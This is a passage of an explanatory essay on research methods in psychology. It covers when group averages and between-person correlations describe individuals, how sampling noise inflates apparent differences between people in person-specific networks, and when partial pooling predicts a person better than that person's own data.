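A correlation between people doesn't even show the sign of the average effect, because the two can have opposite signs, as they do for the three drinkers. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009) adopt a distinction between results that are true "of the average" and results that are true "in general", meaning true of each individual. An experiment may establish something about the average, but a correlation between people describes how they differ. For example,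 if genetic differences account for 80% of the variation in height, it doesn't follow that genes account for 80% of one person's height, since with only one person there would be no variation to explain.

### Counting the people who show an effect

We can make a claim about most people even if the effect is reversed in some of them, as long as we know roughly how many. If an effect is positive in 80% of a population, a psychologist who knows nothing else about a client should expect it to be positive in that client, and will be wrong about one client in five.

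The average effect doesn't determine what share of people have a positive effect. If a training course lowers the test scores of 60% of people by one point and raises those of the other 40% by four points, the average change is +1, although most people do worse. If individual effects follow a bell curve, a positive average does mean that most people have a positive effect, but the majority may be slim. It is 84% when the average equals one standard deviation of the individual effects, but only 58% when the average equals 0.2 standard deviations.

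Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues (2020) note in *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* that people with mood disorders have higher average levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. But when researchers repeated a single-subject study in 30 people, the within-person association between mood and cortisol differed greatly from one person to another. Zuidersma and colleagues argue that a series of such studies, each analysed separately, can show whether an association holds for most people.

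Some critics of group averages want researchers to report such counts routinely. Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness of Behavior*, propose that researchers report an effect's pervasiveness, meaning how many people in the sample show it. They illustrate the need with four invented sets of results for 50 people who take a test twice. The average gain is 57.36 points and highly significant (p < 0.001) in every set. All 50 people improve in two of the sets, but three people do worse in one of the remaining sets and six do worse in the other.

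The average and the significance test don't show how many such people there are, but the standard deviation helps to roughly estimate it. In the last set, the average is 57.36 and the standard deviation is 47.97. A bell curve with those values has about 12% of its area below zero, which is six people in 50. Readers can make this estimate for any study that reports the spread of individual changes, but not for an experiment that tests each person under only one condition, because it doesn't measure individual changes.

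Experiments of that kind can even produce a result that probably fits no one. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, describe a study by Birnbaum in which some participants rated how large the number 9 is and others rated 221. The ratings for 9 were higher, apparently because people compared 9 with other small numbers, but hardly anyone who saw both numbers would call 9 larger.

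McManus and colleagues also surveyed 588 laypeople and 244 researchers about how they read published claims that "people" judged one thing worse than another. Between 73% and 88%, depending on the group and on how complex the effect was, thought the claim was meant to describe most of the study's participants. Larger majorities thought it should describe most participants if it is to support a general theory of how individual minds work.

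The researchers then reanalysed data behind published claims, including one that two of them had made. On average, participants in that study rated someone who helped a stranger as morally better than someone who helped a relative. But if the helper had to choose between the two, participants rated helping the stranger as morally worse. Only 62 of 203 participants (31%) in one experiment and 59 of 203 (29%) in another showed this whole pattern.

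Across ten publications, the share of participants who matched the published claim ran from 3% to 50%. McManus and colleagues were searching for examples of the problem, so these figures don't show how common it is. The 3% figure comes from a claim that the group averages did not fully support either. Participants also counted only if they fitted every part of a claim, so the share could be low even if most people fitted each part. For example, if 56% of people showed each half of the helping pattern, and the two halves were unrelated, only 31% would show both.

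McManus and colleagues also consider the objection that the group pattern was still the most common one. About 30% of their participants showed it, while the next most common pattern fitted only 13%. They agree that the group pattern is the best guess for a new participant, but that guess would be wrong about 70% of the time. They argue that a psychologist looking for a general law of the mind needs more than the most frequent pattern.

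This demand for counts is also a constructive reply to the ergodicity critique. The share of people who show an effect is a sample statistic, but it supports a conclusion about individuals without ergodicity. If a study finds the effect in 45 of 50 representative people, we have good reason to expect it in the next person, even if the 50 differ in their usual levels, in the size of the effect and, in five cases, in its sign. Speelman and McGann accept the critique in a strong form, writing that averages generalise only to other averages and that conclusions about individuals require an ergodic sample, but such counts are an exception to the second claim.

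A count can also guide further research. If one person in ten reacts the opposite way, researchers can ask what sets those people apart, and an answer would improve predictions about both groups. Speelman and McGann list this among the advantages of their method, along with the ease of combining counts from several studies.

To claim that most of a population shows an effect, a researcher has to reject what McManus and colleagues call the majority null hypothesis, that at most half of the population shows it. With a simple one-sided test at the 5% level, at least 32 people in a sample of 50 must show the effect. Even then, the count covers only how people responded in one study, and some of them might respond differently next month. Noise also affects the count, since someone with a small positive effect can easily show a negative one in a single session. McManus and colleagues report four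 experiments that rule out several explanations of this sort for the low shares of people who showed the effects.

### What a single survey can test

Cross-sectional data can't test whether a within-person association has the same direction in everyone, or in most people, because one measurement per person isn't enough to estimate the association for any individual.

The same data can support a claim about where most people stand relative to the average. If kindness and honesty have a between-person correlation of 0.6 and the scores follow a normal distribution, about 70% of people who are above average in kindness are also above average in honesty. With a correlation of 0.2, the figure is about 56%.

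A survey can also reveal that a questionnaire works differently in different groups, such as men and women or speakers of two languages. But a factor model that fits the whole sample doesn't necessarily describe each person in it. Molenaar, Huizenga and Nesselroade (2003) demonstrated this in *The relationship between the structure of interindividual and intraindividual variability* by simulating people whose answers over time had different structures, so that one person might have one underlying factor and another two. A simple factor model could still fit the differences between these people, and its results could be entirely unrelated to the structure within any of them.

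A smaller example shows how a model can fit a population without fitting any of its members. Suppose a questionnaire has four items, and a separate coin toss for each person and item decides whether her answers to it reflect her extraversion (a loading of 1) or don't (a loading of 0). Extraversion has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. Any two items vary together only in the quarter of people for whom both reflect extraversion, so their covariance is 0.25. A one-factor model that gives every item a loading of 0.5 reproduces all of these covariances exactly (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) and treats the remaining variance as error. Yet no one has a loading of 0.5 on any item, and all four items reflect extraversion in only one person in 16.

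Standard factor analysis can miss differences in factor structure between people because it uses only averages and covariances. A researcher could detect these differences by analysing the right subgroups separately, but she can't tell from a single survey which people belong in which subgroup. The simulation and the coin-toss example show that a misleading fit is possible, not that it is common. A good fit for the Big Five across people is therefore compatible with either the same five factors in every person or a different structure in each.

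Researchers also disagree about what such a factor could explain. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) replies to Weinberger's argument that if a trait is a cause at all, it must be a cause within a person. Borsboom and two colleagues had earlier defended a narrower reading of the standard models, on which differences in a trait can cause differences in test scores even if the trait has no causal role in any individual. If Weinberger is right, anyone who treats the extraversion factor as a cause is also making a claim about what happens inside each person, and a good fit across people is not enough to support that claim. On the narrower reading, the factor may explain why one person scores higher than another, but not what produced either person's answers.

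## How noisy estimates exaggerate differences between people

To find out whether an effect has the same direction in everyone, researchers have to measure each person many times and estimate the effect separately for each. These estimates would differ even if the true effect were the same in everyone, because each is based on a limited number of observations. Some defenders of group data therefore argue that critics have mistaken sampling error for real differences between people, and that people are more alike than they appear in studies of individuals.

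### Where the extra spread comes from

Each person's estimate is her true value plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the variances add up:

variance of the estimates = variance of the true values + average squared standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the error in one person's estimate. Suppose that people are more honest on days when they are kinder, and that the slopes linking the two average 0.30 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If we estimate each person's slope with a standard error of 0.25, the variance of the estimates is:

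0.10² + 0.25² = 0.0100 + 0.0625 = 0.0725

The estimates then have a standard deviation of 0.27, nearly three times the true one. If the slopes and errors follow bell curves, about 13 people in 100 will appear to have a reversed slope, meaning they seem less honest on their kinder days. Only about 1 person in 1,000 actually has a reversed slope.

Four times as many independent observations per person would halve the standard error and lower the share of people who appear reversed from about 13% to about 3%. Recruiting more people wouldn't lower that share, because the new participants would be just as likely to appear reversed.

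Researchers can also rearrange the formula and subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimates. In the example, this gives 0.0725 − 0.0625 = 0.01, the true variance. But this method requires accurate standard errors. If a researcher underestimates them, some of the noise will stay in the result and look like real differences between people.

When nearly everyone has a positive effect, noise also makes a raw count of the people who show it too low. Errors push some of their estimates below zero, and few people have a true effect below zero that errors could push above it.

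### Identical people with different networks

Many recent claims about heterogeneity come from person-specific networks, which are diagrams of variables such as "sad" and "relaxed", with a line between any two that are associated after controlling for all the others. Researchers estimate one network per person from that person's time series and compare the networks. Hoekstra, Epskamp and Borsboom (2023) asked in *Heterogeneity in Individual Network Analysis* how different the estimated networks would look if everyone were the same.

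The argument begins with a thought experiment in which everyone has the same five variables and all ten possible connections between them are real. The estimation method has a sensitivity of 50%, meaning it detects a real connection half the time. Earlier simulations suggest roughly this sensitivity with 50 observations per person.

The probability that a given connection appears in both of two people's networks is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so two networks share on average 25% of the possible connections. Hoekstra and colleagues generated three networks as an illustration, and the pairs shared 10%, 20% and 40%. Two networks are identical only if each of the ten possible connections is either present in both or absent from both. The chance of this is 0.5 for each connection and 0.5¹⁰, or less than 0.1%, for all ten.

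Even when better data raise the sensitivity to 90%, two networks share about 81% of the connections but are identical only 13.7% of the time.

False positives have a similar effect. Suppose that none of the ten connections is real and the method wrongly includes each of them 10% of the time. Two people's networks will again be identical only 13.7% of the time, although there is nothing to find in either person. (The paper gives the average overlap in this case as 10%, but by its own measure it should be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.)

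The thought experiment treats all connections as equally strong, so Hoekstra and colleagues followed it with a simulation. They used three network structures:

- an artificial chain of eight variables with strong connections between neighbours
- a network of seven mood variables estimated from one clinical patient
- a dense network of six mood variables with mostly weak connections, estimated from 129 patients

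In each simulated population, everyone had the same network. The populations had 50, 100 or 200 people, with 50, 100, 200 or 400 observations per person, and the researchers repeated every condition 100 times. They analysed the data with three estimation methods and checked four ways researchers look for heterogeneity. Ideally, none of the four would have shown any.

With 50 observations each, three simulated people from the chain population appeared to have little in common. Their networks of associations within the same moment contained 36%, 14% and 46% of all possible connections. Their temporal networks, which show how each variable predicts the others at the next measurement, contained 44%, 0% and 32%. With 400 observations each, the method found all seven real same-moment connections in all three people, and the rest were mainly a few weak false ones. The temporal networks still contained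 between 37% and 63% of possible connections. The apparent differences were larger for the two structures based on patients.

Researchers often judge which symptom matters most in a patient by its strength, a measure of centrality that adds up the symptom's connections in the network, ignoring their signs. If the measure works well, strengths should correlate highly between two people with the same network. Temporal networks have separate strengths for incoming and outgoing connections. For the one-patient structure, the median correlations between people rose from 0.13 and 0.009 to 0.86 and 0.94 as the series got longer. For the dense structure, they stayed low, at 0.23 and 0.002. A therapist who used such networks to choose a treatment target could therefore choose different symptoms for two patients whose symptoms interact in exactly the same way.

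A multilevel model analyses everyone together and estimates the standard deviation of each connection across people. Under one published rule, a connection counts as truly heterogeneous if this standard deviation exceeds one. Few connections passed that threshold even with 50 people and 50 observations each. With 200 people and 400 observations each, none of the same-moment connections did.

**Counting shared connections.** A method called GIMME first looks for connections that improve the model for most people, usually at least 75% of the sample, and then adds connections for single individuals. Every connection it finds in a homogeneous population should be a shared one. The actual shares were far lower in short series:

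| Structure | Shared connections, 50 observations each | Shared connections, 400 observations each |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial chain | 7% | 97% |
| One patient | 9% | 64% |
| 129 patients | 10% | 64% |

The share also fell as the number of people rose, so a larger study would have seemed to show more heterogeneity. The simulated data came from a slightly different type of model than the one GIMME assumes, which may have put GIMME at a disadvantage. But the results were similar when Hoekstra and colleagues generated data from the type of model GIMME assumes.

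They conclude that even under ideal conditions, researchers may need at least 200 observations per person to compare networks, and more than 400 if the connections are weak. Many studies have about 60. One example they give is a 2020 study of individual personality networks by Beck and Jackson, which they also list among the works that claimed evidence of heterogeneity.

This is a serious problem for those claims, but it doesn't refute them. The simulation shows that short series would produce apparent differences even among identical people, but not that the people in the real studies were identical. It also measures only false alarms, because nobody in the simulated populations truly differed. A method that never reported differences would have scored perfectly. The multilevel model and GIMME did best, but we can't tell from these results how often either would miss real heterogeneity.

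### Testing whether everyone's effect has the same sign

In the example of kindness and honesty, even the figure of 1 in 1,000 reversed slopes depends on the assumption that people's slopes follow a bell curve. A bell curve always has a tail below zero, so choosing one assumes in advance that some slopes are reversed.

Haaf and Rouder (2018), in *Some do and some don't?*, avoid this by comparing several models. One assumes that everyone's effect is positive but varies in size. Others assume that everyone has the same effect, that nobody has any effect, or that some people have a positive effect and the rest have none. A final model assumes that effects follow an ordinary bell curve, which allows some people's effects to be reversed. They compare how well two models predict the data using a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 6 means that one model predicted the data six times as well as the other.

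Haaf and Rouder argue that sorting people by whether each person's confidence interval excludes zero overstates diversity, because noise will spread people across the categories even if everyone's effect is positive. In one experiment they reanalysed, 33 people judged whether a digit was above or below five, just after another digit had flashed on the screen. People usually respond faster if both digits are on the same side of five. The observed effects spanned about 50 milliseconds, and some were negative. After the model accounted for noise, the estimates ranged from almost zero to 11 milliseconds, and the best model was the one in which everyone had the same small effect.

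*Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?* (Rouder and Haaf, 2021) reports a larger test with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in. They are usually slower when the word names a different colour, but in a dataset of 121 people, nine showed the opposite pattern.

Noise alone could easily produce nine reversals. Rouder and Haaf put the spread of response times from trial to trial at about 200 milliseconds in tasks like this, and the dataset has about 50 trials per person in each condition. The standard error is then 200/√50, or 28 milliseconds, for one person's average in one condition and 40 milliseconds for the difference between two conditions. If everyone's true effect were 50 milliseconds, a typical value, about 13 of the 121 people would still show a reversed effect.

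In the formal comparison, the model in which everyone's effect is positive predicted the data 6.43 times as well as the model that allows reversals. This ratio, called the Bayes factor, was still 4.66 when the researchers changed their prior assumptions to expect larger effects and larger differences between people. Both values are moderate evidence that nobody in the sample had a truly reversed effect.

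The same test can detect real reversals. In another experiment, 58 people judged whether a pattern tilted slightly left or right. On average they responded 85 milliseconds faster to right tilts, but the model that allows reversals predicted the data about 1,700 times as well as the model that forbids them. Six people were more likely than not to have a bias towards the left, though the odds reached 10 to 1 for only one of them. So a researcher can have overwhelming evidence that some people are reversed without being very confident which people they are.

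These results are about response times in laboratory tasks, where an experimenter controls what each person sees and can easily run hundreds of trials. Rouder and Haaf recommend at least 100 trials per person in each condition. Someone who reports her kindness and honesty once a day would need more than three months to give 100 reports, and nobody controls what happens to her between reports.

Noisy data can also make people look more alike than they are. If the estimates are too imprecise to tell people apart, model comparison may favor a model without individual differences because it is simpler. Rouder and Haaf treat such a result mainly as a sign that the study was too imprecise to detect differences. Defenders of group data who argue that person-specific estimates are too noisy to show that people differ therefore can't use the same estimates to show that people are alike.

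### How much of the spread in Fisher's data is noise?

Part of the spread in the person-specific correlations of Fisher and colleagues is sampling error, and we can estimate how much and subtract it.

In their first sample, 78 people gave about 130 observations each. The person-specific correlation between depressed mood and worry averaged 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across people. The standard error of a correlation *r* from *n* independent observations is roughly (1 − *r*²)/√*n*, which is 0.074 here. Removing that noise lowers the standard deviation only slightly, to √(0.22² − 0.074²) = 0.21.

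But the observations were not independent. Someone who is worried at noon will probably still be worried a few hours later, so her second report adds less information than a report from a fresh occasion would. If two unrelated series both carry over from one measurement to the next with a coefficient of *p*, the variance of the estimated correlation between them grows by a factor of:

(1 + *p*²) / (1 − *p*²)

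The factor is 1.67 when *p* is 0.5 and 2.9 when *p* is 0.7. At 0.7, 130 observations are worth only about 45 independent ones. Applied to depressed mood and worry, the correction looks like this:

| Carry-over | Standard error of one person's correlation | Share of the observed variance due to noise | Standard deviation left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 11% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 19% | 0.20 |
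| 0.7 | 0.13 | 33% | 0.18 |

These figures are only an illustration, because the coefficients are not from the study and the formula is for unrelated series, while mood and worry were clearly related in most of these people. However, when Fisher and colleagues removed carry-over from the data, their ratio of individual to group spread fell only slightly.

Noise therefore seems to explain a modest part of the spread in this sample, and most of the differences between people are probably real. The objection would be much stronger against a study with shorter series. If each person had given only about 43 observations and the carry-over had been 0.7, sampling error alone could have produced the entire standard deviation of 0.22.

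### The Individual Network Invariance Test

After showing how easily noise can pass for heterogeneity, Hoekstra, Epskamp and Borsboom helped develop a test that takes noise into account. The Individual Network Invariance Test (INIT) works as follows:

1. Take the time series of two or more people who answered the same questions.
2. Fit a model in which every connection may have a different strength in each person.
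3. Fit a second model in which each connection must have the same strength in all of them.
4. Compare the two with the AIC. If the first model has the lower AIC, count the people as different.

This resembles the test that Voelkle and colleagues used, except that it compares people with each other, not with a cross-section. The AIC's penalty for complexity guards against noise. Separate networks will always fit at least slightly better because they can fit each person's random errors, so the test requires an improvement large enough to justify the extra estimates.

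In *Towards precision in the diagnostic profiling of patients*, Ebrahimi, Borsboom and colleagues (2024) applied the test to 73 Dutch outpatients with depression who were awaiting treatment. The patients received surveys on their phones five times a day for 28 days and completed an average of 115 out of 140. The researchers combined the answers into scores for six symptoms, such as depressed mood, restlessness and lethargy. They sorted the patients into 23 groups of two to six people with the same overall depression severity score, and ran the test within each group.

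Separate networks fitted better in groups that contained 46 of the 73 patients, or 63%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 41% to 82%, because there were only 23 groups. To check how much of this could be a false alarm, Ebrahimi and colleagues simulated data in which all 73 patients had the same network, keeping the real group sizes and pattern of missing answers. On average, the test wrongly counted 2.2% of patients as different. The highest figure in 100 simulations was 17.8%, well below the lower end of the confidence interval.

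This is the best evidence in these studies that heterogeneity remains after a correction for noise. However, the 63% of patients who counted as different don't necessarily each differ from most others with the same severity. If one person in a group of five has an unusual network, the test may select separate networks for the whole group, and all five then count as different. The false-positive rate might also be higher in real data than in the simulations, because the simulated patients followed the statistical model exactly. Real answers can depart from it, for instance if someone keeps choosing the bottom of the scale.

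The test also cannot show where the differences lie, because, as *The Invariance Partial Pruning Approach to The Network Comparison* points out, existing tests for comparing single-person networks are global. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe three women in their early twenties with the same severity score. In one, lethargy preceded a loss of pleasure by three hours, while in another the loss of pleasure came first. In the third, irritability preceded the loss of pleasure. These contrasts rest on a visual comparison of networks estimated from little more than 100 observations each, which Hoekstra and colleagues had warned against. The test is good evidence that many of these patients differ, but much weaker evidence for any particular description of how they differ.

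A larger study, *Robustness, Generalizability, and Heterogeneity of Dynamic Networks of Psychopathology* (Jover Martínez, Waldorp and colleagues, 2026), found less heterogeneity. The researchers surveyed university students, most of whom had no diagnosis, up to eight times a day for 28 days. Fried, one of the researchers, had co-written the 2019 letter in defense of group data. They measured ten variables, including worry, concentration and self-esteem, and compared every possible pair of 173 students.

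Separate networks fitted better in 3,793 of the 14,878 pairs (25.49%, misprinted in the paper as 24.49%), and a single shared network fitted better in the other 74.51%. Each student belongs to 172 pairs, so a few unusual students can have a large influence on the total. If 24 students each differed from everyone else and the other 149 were all alike, 3,852 pairs would differ, slightly more than the study found. The total is therefore compatible both with most people sharing one network and with differences being spread more evenly.

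The figures of 25% for students and 63% for patients don't show that students are more alike, because one counts pairs and the other counts members of groups. The number of variables also affects how easily differences are detected. With ten variables, each person's networks contain 145 connections, and the AIC adds two points for each one that the model estimates separately, so two separate networks start with a penalty of 290 points. With six variables, there are 51 connections and the penalty is 102 points. Real differences are easier to miss with ten variables, especially as the students answered only about 163 surveys on average. Jover Martínez and colleagues cite work suggesting that networks of eight to ten variables may need considerably more than 200 observations. They don't report a false-positive rate for their sample, so we can't tell how many of the 3,793 differences noise would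 have produced.

Another analysis in the same study shows how much the answer can depend on a technical choice. The researchers first estimated a group network of within-person connections from all the students together. For each student, they then compared a model containing only the connections that were significant in the group with a model that was free to select its own. They used a criterion with an adjustable setting for how strongly it favours simpler models:

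| Preference for simpler models | Students better described by the group's connections |
|---|---|
| Strong (0.5) | 127 of 174 (73%) |
| Weaker (0.25) | 13 of 174 (7%) |
| None (0) | 0 of 174 |

A strong preference for simplicity removes most of the noise, but it also removes weak connections that may be real and particular to one person, while a weak preference keeps both. Jover Martínez and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary, and the students' data can't show which setting is right. The researchers suggest simulating populations whose members are known to be alike or different, to see what result each kind of population would produce.

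Even the 73% is weaker support for group data than it sounds, because the model required students to share only which connections were present and let the strength of each connection differ between them. Forcing the group's connections on everyone also left many estimates close to zero, which suggests that some students lacked some of those connections.

### Similar people can still differ from the group correlation

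Suppose better data showed that all the apparent heterogeneity in a population was noise and that the same process operated in everyone. Researchers could then study a few people intensively and apply the within-person associations they found to the rest. But they still couldn't infer those associations from a survey that measured each person once.

The three drinkers described earlier have identical slopes, yet surveying people like them on a single evening gives a slope with the opposite sign. Measuring each person's slope more precisely would not change that result, because it comes from differences between people's averages.

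Sampling error also can't explain why the average within-person correlation between depressed mood and worry in Fisher's first sample was 0.40, while the correlation across people was 0.71. It pushes some people's estimates up and others down, which widens the spread but mostly cancels out in the average. With 78 people, that average has a standard error of only about 0.025, far smaller than the 0.31 gap.

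Careless or imprecise answers could explain part of that gap. Random errors weaken any correlation, but they weaken within-person correlations more because they make up a larger share of the variation within a person than of the total variation in a survey. More measurements of the same quality would not remove this bias. Correcting for it would require knowing how reliable each person's answers are.

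The Individual Network Invariance Test also can't show whether correlations between people match those within each person, because it compares one person's fluctuations with another's and doesn't use the correlation between people's averages. If the test had favoured a shared network for all 14,878 pairs of students, one description of how worry and concentration vary together over time would have fitted everyone. But students who generally worry more could still have been better at concentrating than those who worry less, even if each student concentrated worse when more worried than usual.

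## When a group average predicts a person better than that person's own data

Group data can be useful for judging one person even when people really differ. A group average will usually be slightly wrong about her, but if her own data are few or noisy, an estimate based on them will usually be further off. This defense of group data requires only that the noise in one person's estimate be larger than the real differences between people.

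### Three estimates of one slope

In the earlier example of kindness and honesty, the slopes within people average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A slope estimated from one person's data has a standard error of 0.25. A psychologist wants to know the slope for a new client from the same population.

If she uses the group average, her error is the gap between the client's true slope and 0.30. Over many clients, the average squared error is the variance of the true slopes, 0.10² = 0.01. If she uses the client's own estimate, her error is the sampling error, and the average squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625, however much people differ.

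She can also use partial pooling, which gives the client's own estimate a weight *w* and the group average the rest:

estimate = *w* × own estimate + (1 − *w*) × group average

If sampling errors are unrelated to the true slopes, the two sources of error add up as follows:

expected squared error = *w*² × 0.0625 + (1 − *w*)² × 0.01

A larger *w* lets in more sampling error, and a smaller one ignores more of what is particular to the client. The total is smallest when the weight equals the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the squared standard error:

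*w* = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0625) = 0.14

| Estimate | Expected squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Client's own data | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Group average | 0.0100 | 0.10 |
| Partial pooling, 14% weight on own data | 0.0086 | 0.093 |

At the best weight, the error of partial pooling is the product of the other two errors divided by their sum, which is always smaller than either. Partial pooling improves only slightly on the group average here, because a client's own estimate contains so little information. If the slopes and errors follow bell curves, the group average is closer to the truth than the client's own estimate for about 76% of clients.

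Partial pooling matters most for people whose estimates look unusual. Suppose a client's own data give a slope of −0.10, so she seems less honest on her kinder days. Combining her slope with the group average of 0.30 gives 0.14 × (−0.10) + 0.86 × 0.30, or about 0.24. Partial pooling moves practically all of the negative estimates in this example above zero, which is nearly always right because hardly any client has a truly negative slope.

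The calculation treats the group average as known. Estimating it from 100 people with equally noisy data would add only about 0.0007 to the average's expected squared error.

### How much data one person needs

The expected squared error of an estimate from a person's own data is inversely proportional to the number of independent observations. To reduce it from 0.0625 to the group average's 0.01, the psychologist needs 6.25 times as many observations. If the client's first estimate came from 16 daily reports, her own data would match the group average's accuracy at 100 reports. Partial pooling would then weight the two estimates equally and have an expected squared error of 0.005.

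The number of reports needed before a client's own estimate is more accurate than the group average depends on how much people really differ. If the true slopes had a standard deviation of 0.30, the group average would have an expected squared error of 0.09, and the client's own estimate would already be better after 16 reports.

In Fisher and colleagues' first sample, a person's own data probably predicted that person better than the group average did. Even with the strongest carry-over considered earlier, noise made up only a third of the variance in people's correlations between depressed mood and worry, so each person's own correlation had about half the expected squared error of the average within-person correlation. With the same carry-over but 43 observations per person instead of about 130, the group average would have predicted better. Critics who collect long series from each person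 therefore have a good answer to this defense.

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, derive the same trade-off for forecasts from linear regressions, where researchers follow many units, such as people or cities, over *T* periods:

- individual forecasts: average squared error = unavoidable error + *h*/*T*
- pooled forecasts: average squared error = unavoidable error + Δ

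Here *h* reflects the noise in estimating each unit's coefficients, and Δ reflects how much the true coefficients differ between units. As the series get longer, the error from individual estimation disappears but the error from pooling remains, so if people differ at all, their own data will eventually predict them better than pooled data. *h* also depends on the situation, because an error in a slope affects the prediction more when the predictor is far from its usual value.

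### Comparisons on simulated and economic data

Pesaran and colleagues tested these methods on house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas. Individual forecasts, which use only an area's own data, were the least accurate for more than half of the areas. Pooling reduced the average squared error by 8%, although individual forecasts did better when the predictors were close to their average values. Partial pooling beat individual forecasts in over 90% of areas, as did combining individual and pooled forecasts. For 187 categories of consumer prices, empirical Bayes, a form of partial pooling that estimates from the data how much the units differ, beat individual forecasts in 98% of cases.

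Simulations of psychological data give results similar to those for cities and prices. Lafit, Meers and Ceulemans (2021), in *A Systematic Study into the Factors that Affect the Predictive Accuracy*, studied models in which each variable depends on all the variables at the previous measurement. They found that pooling information across people prevents overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns that won't recur. Multilevel models, which use partial pooling, also predicted new data better than person-specific models when the sample contained groups of people with similar dynamics.

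Overfitting is a risk even without pooling. A model of this kind with six variables has 36 coefficients to estimate per person, while a simpler model that predicts each variable only from its own previous value has six. In *VAR(1) based models do not always outpredict AR(1) models*, Bulteel, Mestdagh and colleagues (2018) compared the two kinds of model on three psychological datasets and found that the larger models predicted unseen data no better. Estimating connections between variables badly can harm prediction at least as much as leaving them out, even when they may be real.

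Chen, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Idiographic Personality Gaussian Process for Psychological Assessment*, applied partial pooling to the structure of personality. Their model gives everyone a shared set of trait dimensions and lets each person deviate from it. They simulated 10 people answering 20 questions on 30 occasions and compared how well versions of the model predicted answers left out of the fitting. They also measured how far each estimated structure was from the true one, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no resemblance).

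| Version of the model | Unseen answers predicted correctly | Distance from the person's true structure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared structure only | 79.0% | 0.257 |
| Individual structure only | 91.6% | 0.530 |
| Both | 94.2% | 0.128 |

In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the shared structure was closer to each person's true structure than the one estimated from that person's data alone, although the individual version predicted answers better. A model can evidently predict what someone will answer next while misdescribing how her traits are related, so good predictions for a person are weak evidence that the model has her structure right. However, the simulation favoured the shared structure because the researchers gave the simulated people a strong common structure with smaller individual deviations.

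They also studied 93 students, who completed 8,770 personality assessments over three weeks. The model that allowed individual deviations fitted better than the one with only the shared structure, predicting 41.7% of answers correctly against 40.3%, and it generally predicted held-out answers better too. This supports the critics' view that the students really differed. The researchers compared the group structure with a purely individual one only in the simulation, so the student results don't show which of those two would have done better.

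### Comparisons on people's moods

*Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* reports the strongest result for person-specific models. Models built for one person at a time significantly predicted future mood, on at least one measure, for 113 of 143 people (79.0%). Two group models did so for 58.7% and 65.7%. The median error of the person-specific models was between 13.3% and 18.9%, depending on the measure. One group model came close, at 14.5% to 20.4%, while the other had a median error of 20.1% to 23%.

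Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, found a more mixed picture. They followed 24 students for up to a year, used phone sensors to track behaviour such as movement and sleep, and asked for daily ratings of mood and stress from 0 to 100. After they discarded incomplete data, 2,786 data points remained, or about 116 per student. They trained a group model on everyone's data, a hybrid that also knew which student each rating came from, and a separate model for each student. The results for happiness were typical:

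| Model | Typical error in points | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 22.7 | 0.38 |
| Hybrid | 20.3 | 0.50 |
| Separate for each student | 18.8 | −0.09 |

The separate models had the smallest error but a negative R², which means they did worse than a constant guess at each student's own mean. A low error can still give a negative R² because a student's own mean is a much harder standard than the mean of the whole group. The separate models were also at a disadvantage because the researchers trained each on half of a student's data, while the other two models used four-fifths of the data.

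Knowing each student's usual mood helped most. A model given only each student's identity did about as well as the hybrid, so the phone data added little. For the best-predicted rating, identity alone explained about half of the variance. If half of the variance lies between people, a single report is as close to a person's usual level, on average, as the group average is. A day or two of a person's own data can therefore predict her usual mood better than the group average does, but it takes months of her data to better predict how her mood responds to sleep.

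The group model failed on students it had not seen before, with an R² between −0.11 and 0.01. But this wasn't a fair test of the defense, because the model was trained on raw ratings, which mix differences between students with changes within each student. The calculation above uses an average of within-person slopes.

High accuracy in person-specific models doesn't show that they beat group data unless researchers also test a group model. Beck and Jackson (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences*, built separate models for 104 students to predict whether they would feel lonely, procrastinate or study about four hours later. Average accuracy was 87% for loneliness, about 82% for procrastination and 77% to 79% for studying, but they didn't fit a pooled model. High accuracy is also easy to achieve for rare events. If someone feels lonely on one occasion in ten, always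 predicting "not lonely" is right 90% of the time. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the loneliness models averaged 0.70 to 0.76, so they did predict better than chance.

Beck and Jackson also report that the most important predictors differed greatly between students, and that no predictor was among the top five for more than 40% of them. They take this as evidence that people procrastinate or feel lonely for different reasons. But each student gave only about 57 reports on average, and the models were trained on three-quarters of these, with up to 68 candidate predictors. With so little data, even students with identical psychology would probably have had different top predictors, just as Hoekstra and colleagues found different networks for identical simulated people.

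### Which average wins

The average that beats a noisy personal estimate is an average of within-person effects, and researchers can calculate it only by measuring many people repeatedly. A cross-sectional correlation between traits is a different quantity. If a psychologist uses it to guess how a client's states vary together, the guess contains a second error, the gap between the survey's value and the average within-person effect:

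expected squared error = true variance + gap²

Suppose a survey finds that people who are one point kinder than others are 0.60 points more honest, while the average slope within people is still 0.30. The expected squared error of using the survey's slope is 0.01 + 0.30² = 0.10, which is larger than the 0.0625 for the client's own estimate from 16 reports. Surveying more people would not help, because the gap between the two slopes doesn't come from sampling error.

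The gap can be much larger. *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Automated Time Series Analysis* recounts a study by Tennen and Affleck of people with chronic pain. Patients who had more desirable events than others also had more undesirable ones, with a correlation of 0.50. But within patients, days with more desirable events tended to have fewer undesirable ones, with an average correlation of −0.25. Guessing zero for every patient would therefore give a better estimate of the correlation within one patient's life than using 0.50.

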